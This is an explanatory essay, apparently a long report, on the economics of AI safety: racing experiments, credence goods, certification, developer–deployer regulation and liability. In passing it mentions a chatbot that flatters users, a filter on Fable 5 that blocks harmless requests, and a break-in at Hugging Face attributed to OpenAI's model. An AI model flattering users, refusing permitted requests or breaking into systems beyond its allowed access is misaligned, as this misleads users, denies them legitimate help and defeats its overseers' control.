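| You | Your rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

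A single Unsafe move against a Safe rival wins the whole prize at little risk, even in the 90% group. The rival then has to choose Unsafe at some point to catch up. If both keep doing this in the 60% and 90% groups, they end up much poorer than two players who always choose Safe. In the 10% group they would end up slightly richer, so choosing Unsafe there makes sense even for the pair.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

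The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and about 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the coefficient was 0.61 to 0.64, which means their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. For a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, a coefficient of 0.61 raises the chance to about 65%.

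The estimated effect is smaller in the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. The coefficient is 0.28, which would raise a 50% chance of Unsafe play to 57%, and it falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs that played unsafely throughout, not from players responding to their rival's last move.

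The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was significant when the analysis included the player's first move (*p* = 0.048) but not without it (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind. But a calm player who understood the instructions would also choose Unsafe when half a step behind a rival who plays Safe, because under these rules that is the only way to catch up.

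They also built a model in which players copy successful strategies from each other. At a maximum risk of 10%, the model favours always choosing Unsafe; at 60%, starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival; and at 90%, starting with Safe and then copying the rival. In the version that fits the data best, copying is so noisy that a player who compares strategies adopts one that earns 10 units more only 52.5% of the time, barely above chance. The fit therefore adds little to the evidence from the observed choices.

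The experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and the same prize. Testing this would require some participants to develop the technology alone, or to compete for a smaller or more evenly divided prize. The experiment does suggest that people already in a race tend to match a rival's risky move. If firms do the same, cooperation in a stag hunt would be fragile, because one early release could set off others.

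Firms also differ from volunteers playing for a few pounds. They have safety staff, reputations and legal advisers, and they take weeks rather than two minutes to decide. But real developers may be more willing to take risks than the volunteers were, because they can pass part of the harm to others, while a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk.

### What happened in other industries

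Researchers have measured the effect of competition in other fields where people trade speed or profit against quality. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Scientists submit these structures to a public database, which records standard measures of how well each one fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used facts known before a project started to predict how important its protein would be. Proteins predicted to be more important attracted more competing teams, which finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

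Hill and Stein found that the link between a protein's importance and low-quality work was weaker in publicly funded groups whose job was to map many structures and who had less to gain from publishing first. They looked at these groups because important proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain the low quality. But difficult proteins should have caused these groups trouble too, so the weaker link makes the race to publish first a likelier cause.

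Publishing first brought only a modest advantage. In a related paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that the team that published second received about 20% fewer citations than the winner, so the winner got about 56% of the pair's total. In the numerical example of Choi and colleagues' model, two firms would both delay release to test if an early firm kept only 56% of the market. The scientists may have hurried anyway because, in a survey by Hill and Stein, they expected a larger penalty for coming second than the actual one. A developer who overestimates the value of being first could also hurry.

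Competition can also make checkers less strict. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Rules limited the price of a test, so garages competed for customers partly through leniency. Areas with many garages may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure, but the loss of customers shows why even an honest garage would feel pressure to be lenient.

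The garages were lenient because drivers wanted to pass the emissions test and other people breathed the pollution, not because the garages were rushing. AI users may also prefer weaker versions of some safeguards. A filter that also blocks harmless requests, like the one on Fable 5, gives them a reason to choose a less careful rival.

Competition improved quality in software patching. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, studied flaws shared by several companies' products. Companies released a fix faster when more of their direct competitors had the same flaw, and also when the flaw affected companies in other markets.

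One likely reason is that one company's fix can reveal the flaw to attackers and to other companies' customers, which makes a slow company look bad and leaves its users exposed. In a separate 2010 study, Arora and other colleagues found that public disclosure of a flaw made its vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Customers wanted the fix and could see who had supplied it, so competing on speed also improved quality. With protein structures, by contrast, every extra week spent on quality raised the risk of losing the race.

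AI developers face both kinds of pressure, because they test before a release and repair faults after it. Suppose competition raises the chance that a fault gets through testing from 5% to 15%, but cuts the time to repair it from 20 days to 5. If the fault does $1 million of harm a day, the average harm per release falls from $1 million to $750,000. This could describe a chatbot that flatters its users, which a company can withdraw within days of the first complaints. If the harm happens at once and nobody can undo it, as when an attacker copies a dangerous model's weights, faster repair doesn't help and the average harm triples.

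## Customers who cannot tell checked output from unchecked

Customers usually can't see how carefully a firm checked an AI output before selling it. Two reports can read equally well even if an expert looked up every citation in one and nobody checked the other. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the same for both, so the firm that checked has higher costs and no extra income. By contrast, customers can see which companies have supplied a fix for a security flaw, which is partly why companies compete to patch flaws quickly.

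### Lemons and credence goods

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why good used cars can disappear from the market while bad ones, or "lemons", remain. Sellers know how good their cars are but buyers don't, so all cars sell at one price, which reflects average quality. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. When they leave the market, the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars leave too.

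In Akerlof's numerical example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality below 1 will sell. The average quality is then 0.5, so a buyer would pay no more than 0.75. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

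The quality of Akerlof's cars is fixed from the start, whereas a firm that sells AI output chooses how much to check it. But the same problem arises, because customers who can't tell checked output from unchecked will pay only for average quality, so the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. Suppose 100 similar firms sell AI-written reports, and one of them starts making checks that add $10 to the value of each of its reports. The average report is now worth 10 cents more, so at best the careful firm can raise its price by 10 cents, and so can the other 99.

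Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it, such as a car repair. The buyer of a used car, by contrast, finds out how good it is by driving it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) predicts that without rules or repeat business, self-interested sellers of credence goods will always supply the cheap version and charge for the expensive one. Buyers expect this and choose a seller by price alone.

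Some AI output is easy to judge after use, such as a program that crashes at once. A legal summary with one invented precedent is a credence good if the client never looks the case up. Catalini and colleagues argue that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check these in seconds.

People also find it hard to judge the system that produces the output. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) had 1,263 participants make estimates with help from an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. An explanation of how the algorithm worked helped participants recognise its bias but made their decisions worse. Showing them the correct answer after every round improved their decisions, but people who buy a forecast or a legal opinion rarely get that feedback.

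### When a certificate pays for itself

A firm can pay an outsider to certify that it checks its AI outputs. This helps only if enough buyers understand what the certificate means, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A firm has 1,000 buyers who each want one report. A check makes a report worth $10 more to its buyer and costs the firm $6. For $1,000, an examiner will certify that the firm checks the reports it sells as checked. Buyers who understand the certificate will pay the extra $10, so the firm earns $4 more on each of them. The others won't pay extra, so the firm sells them unchecked reports.

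| Buyers who understand the certificate | Extra revenue | Cost of checks | Cost of certificate | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $600 | $1,000 | −$600 |
| 250 | $2,500 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 500 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The firm needs 250 buyers at $4 each to recover the certificate's $1,000 price, so checking is profitable only if more than a quarter of buyers can read the certificate. If only 200 can, the firm checks nothing, even though checking all 1,000 reports would create $4,000 of value.

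The share of buyers who must understand the certificate depends on the firm's size and bargaining power. A firm with 10,000 buyers would need only 2.5% of them to understand the same certificate. If buyers could bargain the extra price down to $8, the firm with 1,000 buyers would earn only $2 on each checked report and would need half its buyers to understand the certificate.

### The quality trap

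Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, add a competitor. Two providers each choose between a low-reliability and a high-reliability AI model. The reliable model is worth *v* more to each user because it makes fewer errors, but it is slower, which costs the user *ℓ*. It also costs the provider *c* more per user to run and a fixed amount *F* to build. A provider with the reliable model can buy certification of intensity *x*, which raises the share of users who understand the difference to

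*λ*(*x*) = *λ*₀ + *ρx*.

Here *λ*₀ is the share who understand it without certification, and *ρ* is how well certification works. On average, users therefore see the reliable model as better by

*λ*(*x*) × *v* − *ℓ*.

All users notice that the model is slow. They also all benefit from its making fewer errors, but only some of them notice that it is reliable.

These invented numbers, in dollars per user in the market, illustrate how this affects the providers' choices. Reliability is worth $10, slowness reduces value by $1, and the reliable model costs $2 more to run and $2 to build. Without certification, 40% of users understand the difference. Certification of intensity *x* raises that share by 10*x* percentage points and costs $0.10 × *x*². Users also have other reasons to prefer a provider, such as how well it works with their software. These preferences are spread evenly from $5 in favour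 of one provider to $5 in favour of the other.

If both providers choose low reliability, each charges $5, gets half the users and earns $2.50. If A switches to the reliable model, its best choice is to certify until 60% of users understand. It then charges $8 and gets 60% of the users, while B charges $4. A takes in 0.6 × ($8 − $2) = $3.60, but certification costs $0.40 and building the model costs $2, so A is left with $1.20.

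| | Profit of A, profit of B |
|---|---|
| Both low | $2.50, $2.50 |
| Only A high | $1.20, $1.60 |
| Only B high | $1.60, $1.20 |
| Both high | $0.50, $0.50 |

Each provider earns more with low reliability whatever the other does, so both choose it. Yet if A alone switched to high reliability, everyone together would be better off by an average of $1.75 per user. The 60% of users who chose A would each get $10 of reliability for $3 in delay and running costs, an average gain of $4.20 across all users. Building and certifying the model would cost $2.40 per user, and another $0.05 would be lost because some users would move to a provider that otherwise suits them less.

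Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. It arises when the reliable model costs more to build than a provider can recover from customers but less than it is worth to everyone. In the example, this happens when building it costs between $0.90 and about $3.84 per user. The two firms earn more when both choose low reliability than when both choose high, so they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Users bear the loss, and the firms therefore have no reason to agree to choose high reliability.

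Zhang and colleagues compare three remedies. Common tests and clearer labels help more users recognise a reliable model. Liability makes the unreliable model more expensive to supply, and a minimum standard bans it. The next table applies each remedy to the example, treating damages as a transfer and leaving out the cost of running the policy.

| Change | What the providers choose | Gain to everyone per user |
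|---|---|---|
| None | Both low | $0 |
| 70% of users understand without certification | One high, one low | $2.20 |
| Unreliable model costs its provider $3 more per user in damages | One high, one low | $2.20 |
| Unreliable model costs its provider $5 more per user in damages | Both high | $3.00 |
| Minimum standard | Both high | $3.00 |

Labels that help another 30% of users recognise a benefit worth $10 give the reliable provider an average advantage of $3, the same as making its rival pay $3 in damages. But even if every user understood the difference, one provider would still choose low reliability and compete on price. A large enough liability would lead both to choose high reliability.

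A minimum standard would also make both providers supply the reliability, but it would cover users who don't need it. If users drafting party invitations valued it at only $4, the standard would leave users and providers together $3 worse off per user. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour standards for uses such as medicine and legal work, where nearly every user has a lot to lose from an error.

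The model may exaggerate the trap, because users in it who don't understand the certificate ignore every other clue. In the example, one provider charges twice as much as the other and is the only one with a certificate, which might make even an uninformed buyer suspect that its product is better. But what people will pay can be a poor guide to quality. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two forecasting experiments in which participants could buy advice on stock prices from algorithms, experts and peers. Participants offered the most for the algorithms' advice, which was no better than the rest.

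### What buyers do with quality labels

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how 330 people choose between good and bad AI systems. Each participant made 30 decisions about skin-cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Earlier research suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own.

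Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. A low score always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons had high scores. The first two percentage columns are calculated from the design, and the last column shows what Erlei and colleagues measured.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Correct if chosen at random | Correct if chosen by high score | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when participants saw scores |
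|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

With six lemons, an AI picked without the score is worse than the average person, while one picked with it is better. Participants who saw scores picked fewer lemons but did not use AI more often. Those who saw no scores learned little over the 30 decisions about how common lemons were, even though they found out after each decision whether the answer was right.

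Another group could see exactly which system was good in a market with nine lemons, but still handed over only 58% of their decisions. If buyers of certified reports were as reluctant, the firm in the certificate example would need about 43% of its buyers to understand the certificate, rather than 25%. The comparison is loose, because these participants could do the task themselves. The experiment also had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it can't show whether labels would lead firms to check more.

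### Whether buyers reward checking

The opposing view is that careful firms will win because their customers have to answer for what they do with AI. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that a hospital or bank can use a system only as fast as it can defend the resulting decisions to patients or regulators, so it will prefer a supplier that can show who checked the system and who could have stopped it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this is "not automatic" and happens only if buyers, insurers and owners ask for such evidence and act on it. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the argument.

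Anthropic has a similar interest. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said "No one says, 'We want a less safe product'" in a December 2025 WIRED article, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. But buyers of AI output may have no equivalent of the crash-test results that let car buyers compare manufacturers.

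Repeat purchases can make a firm careful if customers notice failures. Suppose a client pays $10 extra for each checked report, the check costs the firm $6, and the firm expects the client to buy 24 more. Skipping one check saves $6 but risks $96 in future profit, so it is profitable only if the chance that the client notices an error and leaves is below 6.25%. If 20% of unchecked reports contain an error, the firm will check when clients notice half of these errors (a 10% chance of losing the client) but not when they notice only a quarter (a 5% chance).

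Even when customers can see failures, that may not be enough to make firms check their output. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 participants trade as buyers and sellers. Only sellers knew whether a buyer needed a cheap or an expensive service, but buyers could tell afterwards whether their problem had been solved. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before barely changed the market's efficiency. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often provided too little service unless the rules made them solve the buyer's problem. Dulleck and colleagues note that reputation and competition improved efficiency in earlier experiments with goods whose quality buyers could judge after purchase.

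Competition can also help if buyers get some information before they buy. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models a market where prices are fixed and each buyer sees an imperfect signal of every seller's quality. With more sellers, a seller that cuts quality is less likely to have the best signal, so either quality rises or buyers become more willing to buy. If the signals are too noisy, nobody buys, however many sellers there are.

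Large buyers can demand better information than an ordinary customer could get. Microsoft's *SSPA* programme sets security and privacy rules for its suppliers, including those that work with AI systems, and a new supplier can't start work until it has met the requirements. Microsoft's *FY26 SSPA Program Guide* says that a supplier that leaves required tasks unfinished after 90 days may lose access to the system Microsoft uses to pay it. For sensitive uses of AI, such as those with legal effects on people, suppliers would also need certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to Chris Lippert of Schellman, an audit firm that sells such assessments. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) reports that the March 2026 rules have 63 requirements, down from 67, mainly because Microsoft consolidated or refined those on AI.

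One such customer can be enough to make certification pay. If that customer bought 300 of the 1,000 reports in the certificate example, the firm would earn an extra $1,200, which would cover the $1,000 certificate even if no other buyer understood it. But ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular output is right, so a certified supplier could still deliver an unchecked report. A large customer may also lack the expertise to spot errors. Deloitte's government client published the report with its false references.

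Evidence that buyers pay more for better-checked AI is thinner. Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers. Those customers may also have chosen Anthropic's models for how well they did the work, and sales figures alone can't separate the two reasons. Microsoft's rules make assurance a condition of getting the contract, so suppliers have a reason to pay for it even if Microsoft doesn't pay them more for their work.

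## Developers and deployers who rely on each other's checks

Most AI products involve both a developer and a deployer. Work by either firm makes the final product safer, so each can save money by leaving some of it to the other.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this relationship and find that a weak safety rule that applies only to deployers can leave products less safe than no rule. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in July 2026 (Yildirim, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, 2026).

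In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The model's developer handles training, general tests, safeguards and documentation. The medical software company tests the product for clinical use, has people review its output and watches for errors. The developer can't foresee every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find faults that came with the model.

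### How a weak rule for deployers can backfire

In the simplest version of the model, the developer first brings the technology to a safety level *β*₀. The deployer then raises it to *β*₁, and the two share the revenue. The developer's payoff is

*δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²,

and the deployer's is

(1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)².

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, *δ* is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its safety work, so each additional unit of work costs more than the last.

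The deployer moves last. One more unit of safety brings it (1 − *δ*)*r* and costs it 2*c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀), so it adds (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c*₁) to whatever the developer supplied. The developer expects this and supplies *δr*/(2*c*₀). If they split the revenue equally, *r* is 4, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1, each firm contributes 1 unit and final safety is 2. Each receives 4 in revenue and spends 1 on safety, for a profit of 3.

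Now a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.7. This lowers safety from 2 to 1.7, because the developer now earns more by supplying nothing. The deployer must then do all the work itself, which costs it 1.7² = 2.89 and leaves it 0.51 of its 3.4 in revenue, so it stays in business. The developer earns 3.4 without spending anything, up from 3 before the rule.

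Without the rule, a developer that supplied nothing would have earned only 2, because the deployer would have stopped at a safety level of 1. The rule guarantees the developer a product with a safety level above 1, whatever the developer does.

| Minimum for the deployer | Developer supplies | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
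| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |

A developer that supplies nothing earns twice the minimum, which is more than 3 when the minimum is above 1.5. Any minimum between 1.5 and 2 therefore lowers safety, and one just above 1.5 lowers it most, by almost a quarter. A minimum above 2 raises safety, but the deployer would lose money if it did all the work, so the developer supplies just enough to keep the deployer in business.

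In the example, the developer receives half of the revenue. If its share were 20%, only minimums between 1.8 and 2 would backfire, while at 80%, minimums between about 1.2 and 2 would.

In the paper, the firms can also bargain over the share after they learn of the rule. If they choose the share that maximises their combined payoff, a minimum of 1.7 no longer does harm. They cut the developer's share to just under 30%, which gives the deployer a reason to add about 1.4 units on its own. The developer then supplies the remaining 0.6 because that costs it little, and safety stays at 2. Minimums between about 1.76 and 2 would still backfire. Laufer and colleagues also show an example in which safety is 0.5 without regulation and a minimum of 0.49 backfires despite this bargaining. In their simulations, a minimum could also backfire under other common ways of dividing the gains.

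### When the result would not hold

The full model also lets both firms invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of investment, and the firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, then some weak rule will lower safety. If the market rewards only performance, safety is already zero without regulation, so a rule cannot lower it.

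This matters because customers often can't tell how carefully a firm checked its product. If they paid only a tenth as much for safety in the example (*r* = 0.4), unregulated safety would be 0.2. Only minimums between 0.15 and 0.2 would backfire, and higher ones the firms could afford would raise safety. A weak rule is therefore most dangerous where the market already produces a fair amount of safety.

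The model also assumes that the deployer can replace any work the developer leaves undone. The medical software company may be unable to do this if a fault lies deep in the AI model. Suppose a product in the main example can meet the minimum only if the developer supplies at least 0.8 units. With a minimum of 1.7, a developer that supplies only 0.8 earns 3.4 − 0.64 = 2.76, so it does better by continuing to supply 1. A minimum would now lower safety only if it were above 1.82, and no minimum would lower safety if the developer had to supply a full unit. These results hold only if the regulator's test would detect the missing work.

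### Minimum standards for both firms

The two firms would earn the most together if each supplied 2 units and final safety reached 4. Each would then earn 8 − 4 = 4, but they can't reach this outcome through promises alone. Once the developer has supplied 2, the deployer earns the most, 5, by adding only 1. The developer then earns 2, less than the 3 it would have earned without the agreement. The developer expects this, so it supplies only 1.

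Rules for both firms solve this problem, because the developer can do more in the knowledge that the deployer must also do its part.

| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the final product | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | None | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 6.63 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A strict rule for the deployer alone achieves the same safety as the pair of rules, but the developer takes all the profit, so the deployer would leave the market if its costs rose even slightly. A rule for the developer alone cannot backfire in this model, though it lets the deployer benefit from work that the developer pays for.

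Both firms can gain even if the minimums aren't ideal. Laufer and colleagues prove that both gain if the developer's minimum is slightly above what it would supply anyway and the minimum for the final product rises by twice as much. With minimums of 1.1 and 2.2, for example, each firm earns 3.19. The researchers suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Rules that cover both firms can still lower safety if they are too weak. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1.8 for the final product, the developer supplies 0.5 and earns 3.35, and safety falls to 1.8.

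### Competing deployers and detailed contracts

A popular model may have thousands of deployers, but Laufer and colleagues leave the effects of competition between them to later work. The example extends easily to two deployers who each have their own customers. The developer earns revenue from both, so it has more to gain from safety and supplies 2 units instead of 1, which raises unregulated safety to 3. A rule for the deployers alone now backfires if the minimum is between 2 and 3, and a weak rule can do more harm than it could with one deployer.

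Suppose the two deployers compete for customers who can see how safe each product is, and each earns an extra 1 for every unit by which it leads its rival. Each then adds 1.5 units instead of 1, and safety rises to 3.5. But the developer still leaves work to the deployers, and minimums between about 2.5 and 3.5 still backfire.

A detailed contract could replace regulation, for example by paying the developer only if its model starts at a safety level of 2, and the deployer only if the final product reaches 4. Laufer and colleagues note that contracts with more conditions than a simple revenue share could raise both firms' payoffs. But each firm would have to be able to prove what the other had done. The firms would also choose the safety level that earned them the most, which is too low if outsiders bear part of the harm.

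A contract that simply makes the deployer responsible for safety is a worse bargain. If the deployer did all the work needed to reach 2, the firms would earn 4 together instead of 6, so the developer couldn't compensate the deployer and still gain. Such a contract makes sense for the developer only if the deployer has few alternatives.

### Outside audits and the deployer's own monitoring

Deployers can also do less when someone else checks the developer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that decides how much effort to put into preventing harm and a deployer that decides how closely to monitor the system after adopting it. Monitoring can produce evidence of harm, which helps the deployer recover some of its losses and exposes the developer to penalties. If switching to another developer is expensive, the deployer has less power to use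 that evidence, so it monitors less.

With the numbers in their example, the deployer's monitoring *m* and the developer's effort *x* satisfy

*m* = (0.6 − *x*) × *e*^(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *s*)

and

*x* = 1 − *e*^(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + *Δ*.

The chance of harm is 0.6 − *x*, where *x* is the developer's effort. Effort stops at 0.6, where no harm remains. The cost of switching is *s*, and *Δ* is the strength of outside audits. The first equation shows that the deployer monitors less when there is less harm to find. The second shows that the developer makes more effort when monitoring or audits are stronger.

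Burnat and Davidson report three of the cases below. The two with an audit strength of 0.2 apply their equations to a weaker audit.

| Cost of switching | Strength of audits | Deployer's monitoring | Developer's effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 19% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

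When switching is easy, an audit of strength 0.2 raises the developer's effort by only 0.135. Effort would rise by 0.2 if monitoring stayed the same, but the deployer cuts its monitoring by about half, which cancels about a third of the audit's effect. When switching is hard, the deployer does little monitoring even without an audit, so the loss is much smaller. In this model, the fall in monitoring can never cancel the whole benefit of an audit.

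Burnat and Davidson do not regard the fall in monitoring as a policy failure, because the deployer has less harm left to look for. This is easier to accept in their model than in practice, because monitoring in the model produces evidence but does not directly prevent harm. A hospital that reviews summaries before doctors read them gets evidence and also catches errors in time to prevent harm.

Suppose the deployer's reviews catch 60% of harmful errors before the audit. In the case with cheap switching, the chance of harm before the audit would then be 11% instead of 27%. If the reviews caught only 30% of harmful errors after the audit, the chance would still fall slightly, to just under 10%. It would rise only if the catch rate dropped below about 21%, which could happen if the deployer treated the audit as proof that the model was safe and stopped reviewing its output.

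### What a regulator can measure

Both models become less reassuring if a regulator can't measure safety well. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the regulator sees the true safety level and punishes any firm below the minimum. Suppose instead that it sets a minimum of 2.2 for the deployer, but its test overstates safety by 0.4. Products with a true level of 1.8 would pass, so a rule meant to raise safety from 2 to 2.2 would lower it to 1.8. Even with a perfect test, the regulator couldn't tell whether its minimum was too weak unless it knew how safe products would be without the rule.

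In Burnat and Davidson's model, the regulator or customer can require documentation and access. The developer provides exactly what is required, because more openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. The documentation is therefore equally complete in every row of the table, although the chance of harm ranges from zero to 37%.

A law can divide duties along the supply chain, as the EU's AI Act does. Developers of general-purpose models must generally document them and give information to firms that build on them. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. For high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, the firm that builds the application, which the Act calls its "provider", is responsible for managing risks, showing before sale that the application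 meets the requirements, and monitoring it afterwards. The organisation that uses the software, the only one the Act calls a "deployer", must follow the instructions and have people oversee it.

For the most capable models, this resembles the pair of minimum standards in Laufer and colleagues' second result. Developers of less capable models mainly have to supply documents, so most of the duty to make a high-risk product safe falls on the firm that builds the product. That is closer to the arrangement that can backfire, but we can't infer from Laufer and colleagues' model that it does. Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Burnat and Davidson's numbers are also illustrative.

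Burnat and Davidson point out that the Act lets firms assess some high-risk systems themselves, which gives outsiders little independent evidence. But the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, and this could act like the outside audits in their model. Incident reports could also provide evidence if they are complete and the regulator acts on them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the reporting duty has important limits, and argues that unless regulators interpret it in light of its purpose, cases like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model could go unreported.

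## Liability and insurance

When a firm skips a check because other people bear part of the harm, liability (the legal duty to compensate them) can give it a reason to check. Nobody has to tell the firm which tests to run, but liability works only if the firm expects to pay enough.

### How much a firm should pay

It may seem obvious that a firm should pay for all the harm it does. Choi and colleagues show that in their model, the best liability for a firm with no rivals is lower:

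*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

*D* is the total harm from an unsafe release, and *C* is what customers gain from a safe one. Like *L*, both are measured in multiples of the firm's profit from a safe technology in one period. If the harm is six times that profit (*D* = 6) and customers gain as much as the firm does (*C* = 1), the best liability is 3.

The firm should pay for half the harm here because it receives only half the benefit. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back releases that are worth the risk. The table shows the average gain from releasing one period early instead of running a perfect test first.

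| | 20% chance of being unsafe | 30% chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Firm with a liability of 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm with a liability of 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Firm with a liability of 6 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

Only a liability of 3 makes the firm release early when that is best for everyone and wait when it isn't.

The formula is hard to use in court. Judges normally try to compensate victims in full and don't reduce damages because other people found the product useful. They would also have to estimate *C*. If customers gained three times as much as the firm, the best liability would fall from 3 to 1.5.

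### Heavier liability for a bigger head start

With a rival in the market, liability also has to outweigh the value of getting ahead. In the two-firm race with a perfect test and a 40% chance of an unsafe technology, the necessary liability depends on the market share that an early firm keeps:

| Share an early firm keeps (*k*) | Liability above which a firm waits if its rival waits | Liability above which a firm waits whatever its rival does |
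|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| 0.8 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 2.60 |

In the middle row, when liability rises from 2 to 2.4, a firm that releases early alongside its rival earns 0.144 instead of 0.224. That is less than the 0.158 it earns by waiting, so the equilibrium in which both firms release early disappears. When an early firm keeps 90% of the market, waiting earns less, so liability has to exceed about 2.6 to eliminate that equilibrium.

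The best liability for a single firm may therefore be too low when two firms compete. If the total harm were 4.4 instead of 6, the formula would give a liability of 2.2. At that level, both firms could still rush when *k* is 0.8 or 0.9, even though society as a whole would gain if they waited. A liability of 2.7 would stop them, but it would make a firm with no rival too cautious. That firm would wait whenever its technology was more than 27% likely to be unsafe, although waiting is best for society only above 31%. Choi and colleagues would combine liability with measures to shrink the first-mover advantage, and they accept that regulators may have to restrict early releases directly.

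### Why firms expect to pay less than they owe

A firm can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a start-up with $200 million in assets has a model with a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $10 million test would remove the risk. The test would prevent $20 million of harm on average. But the start-up can lose only its $200 million, so the test would save it just $4 million on average. It therefore skips the test, and doubling the damages wouldn't change that. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

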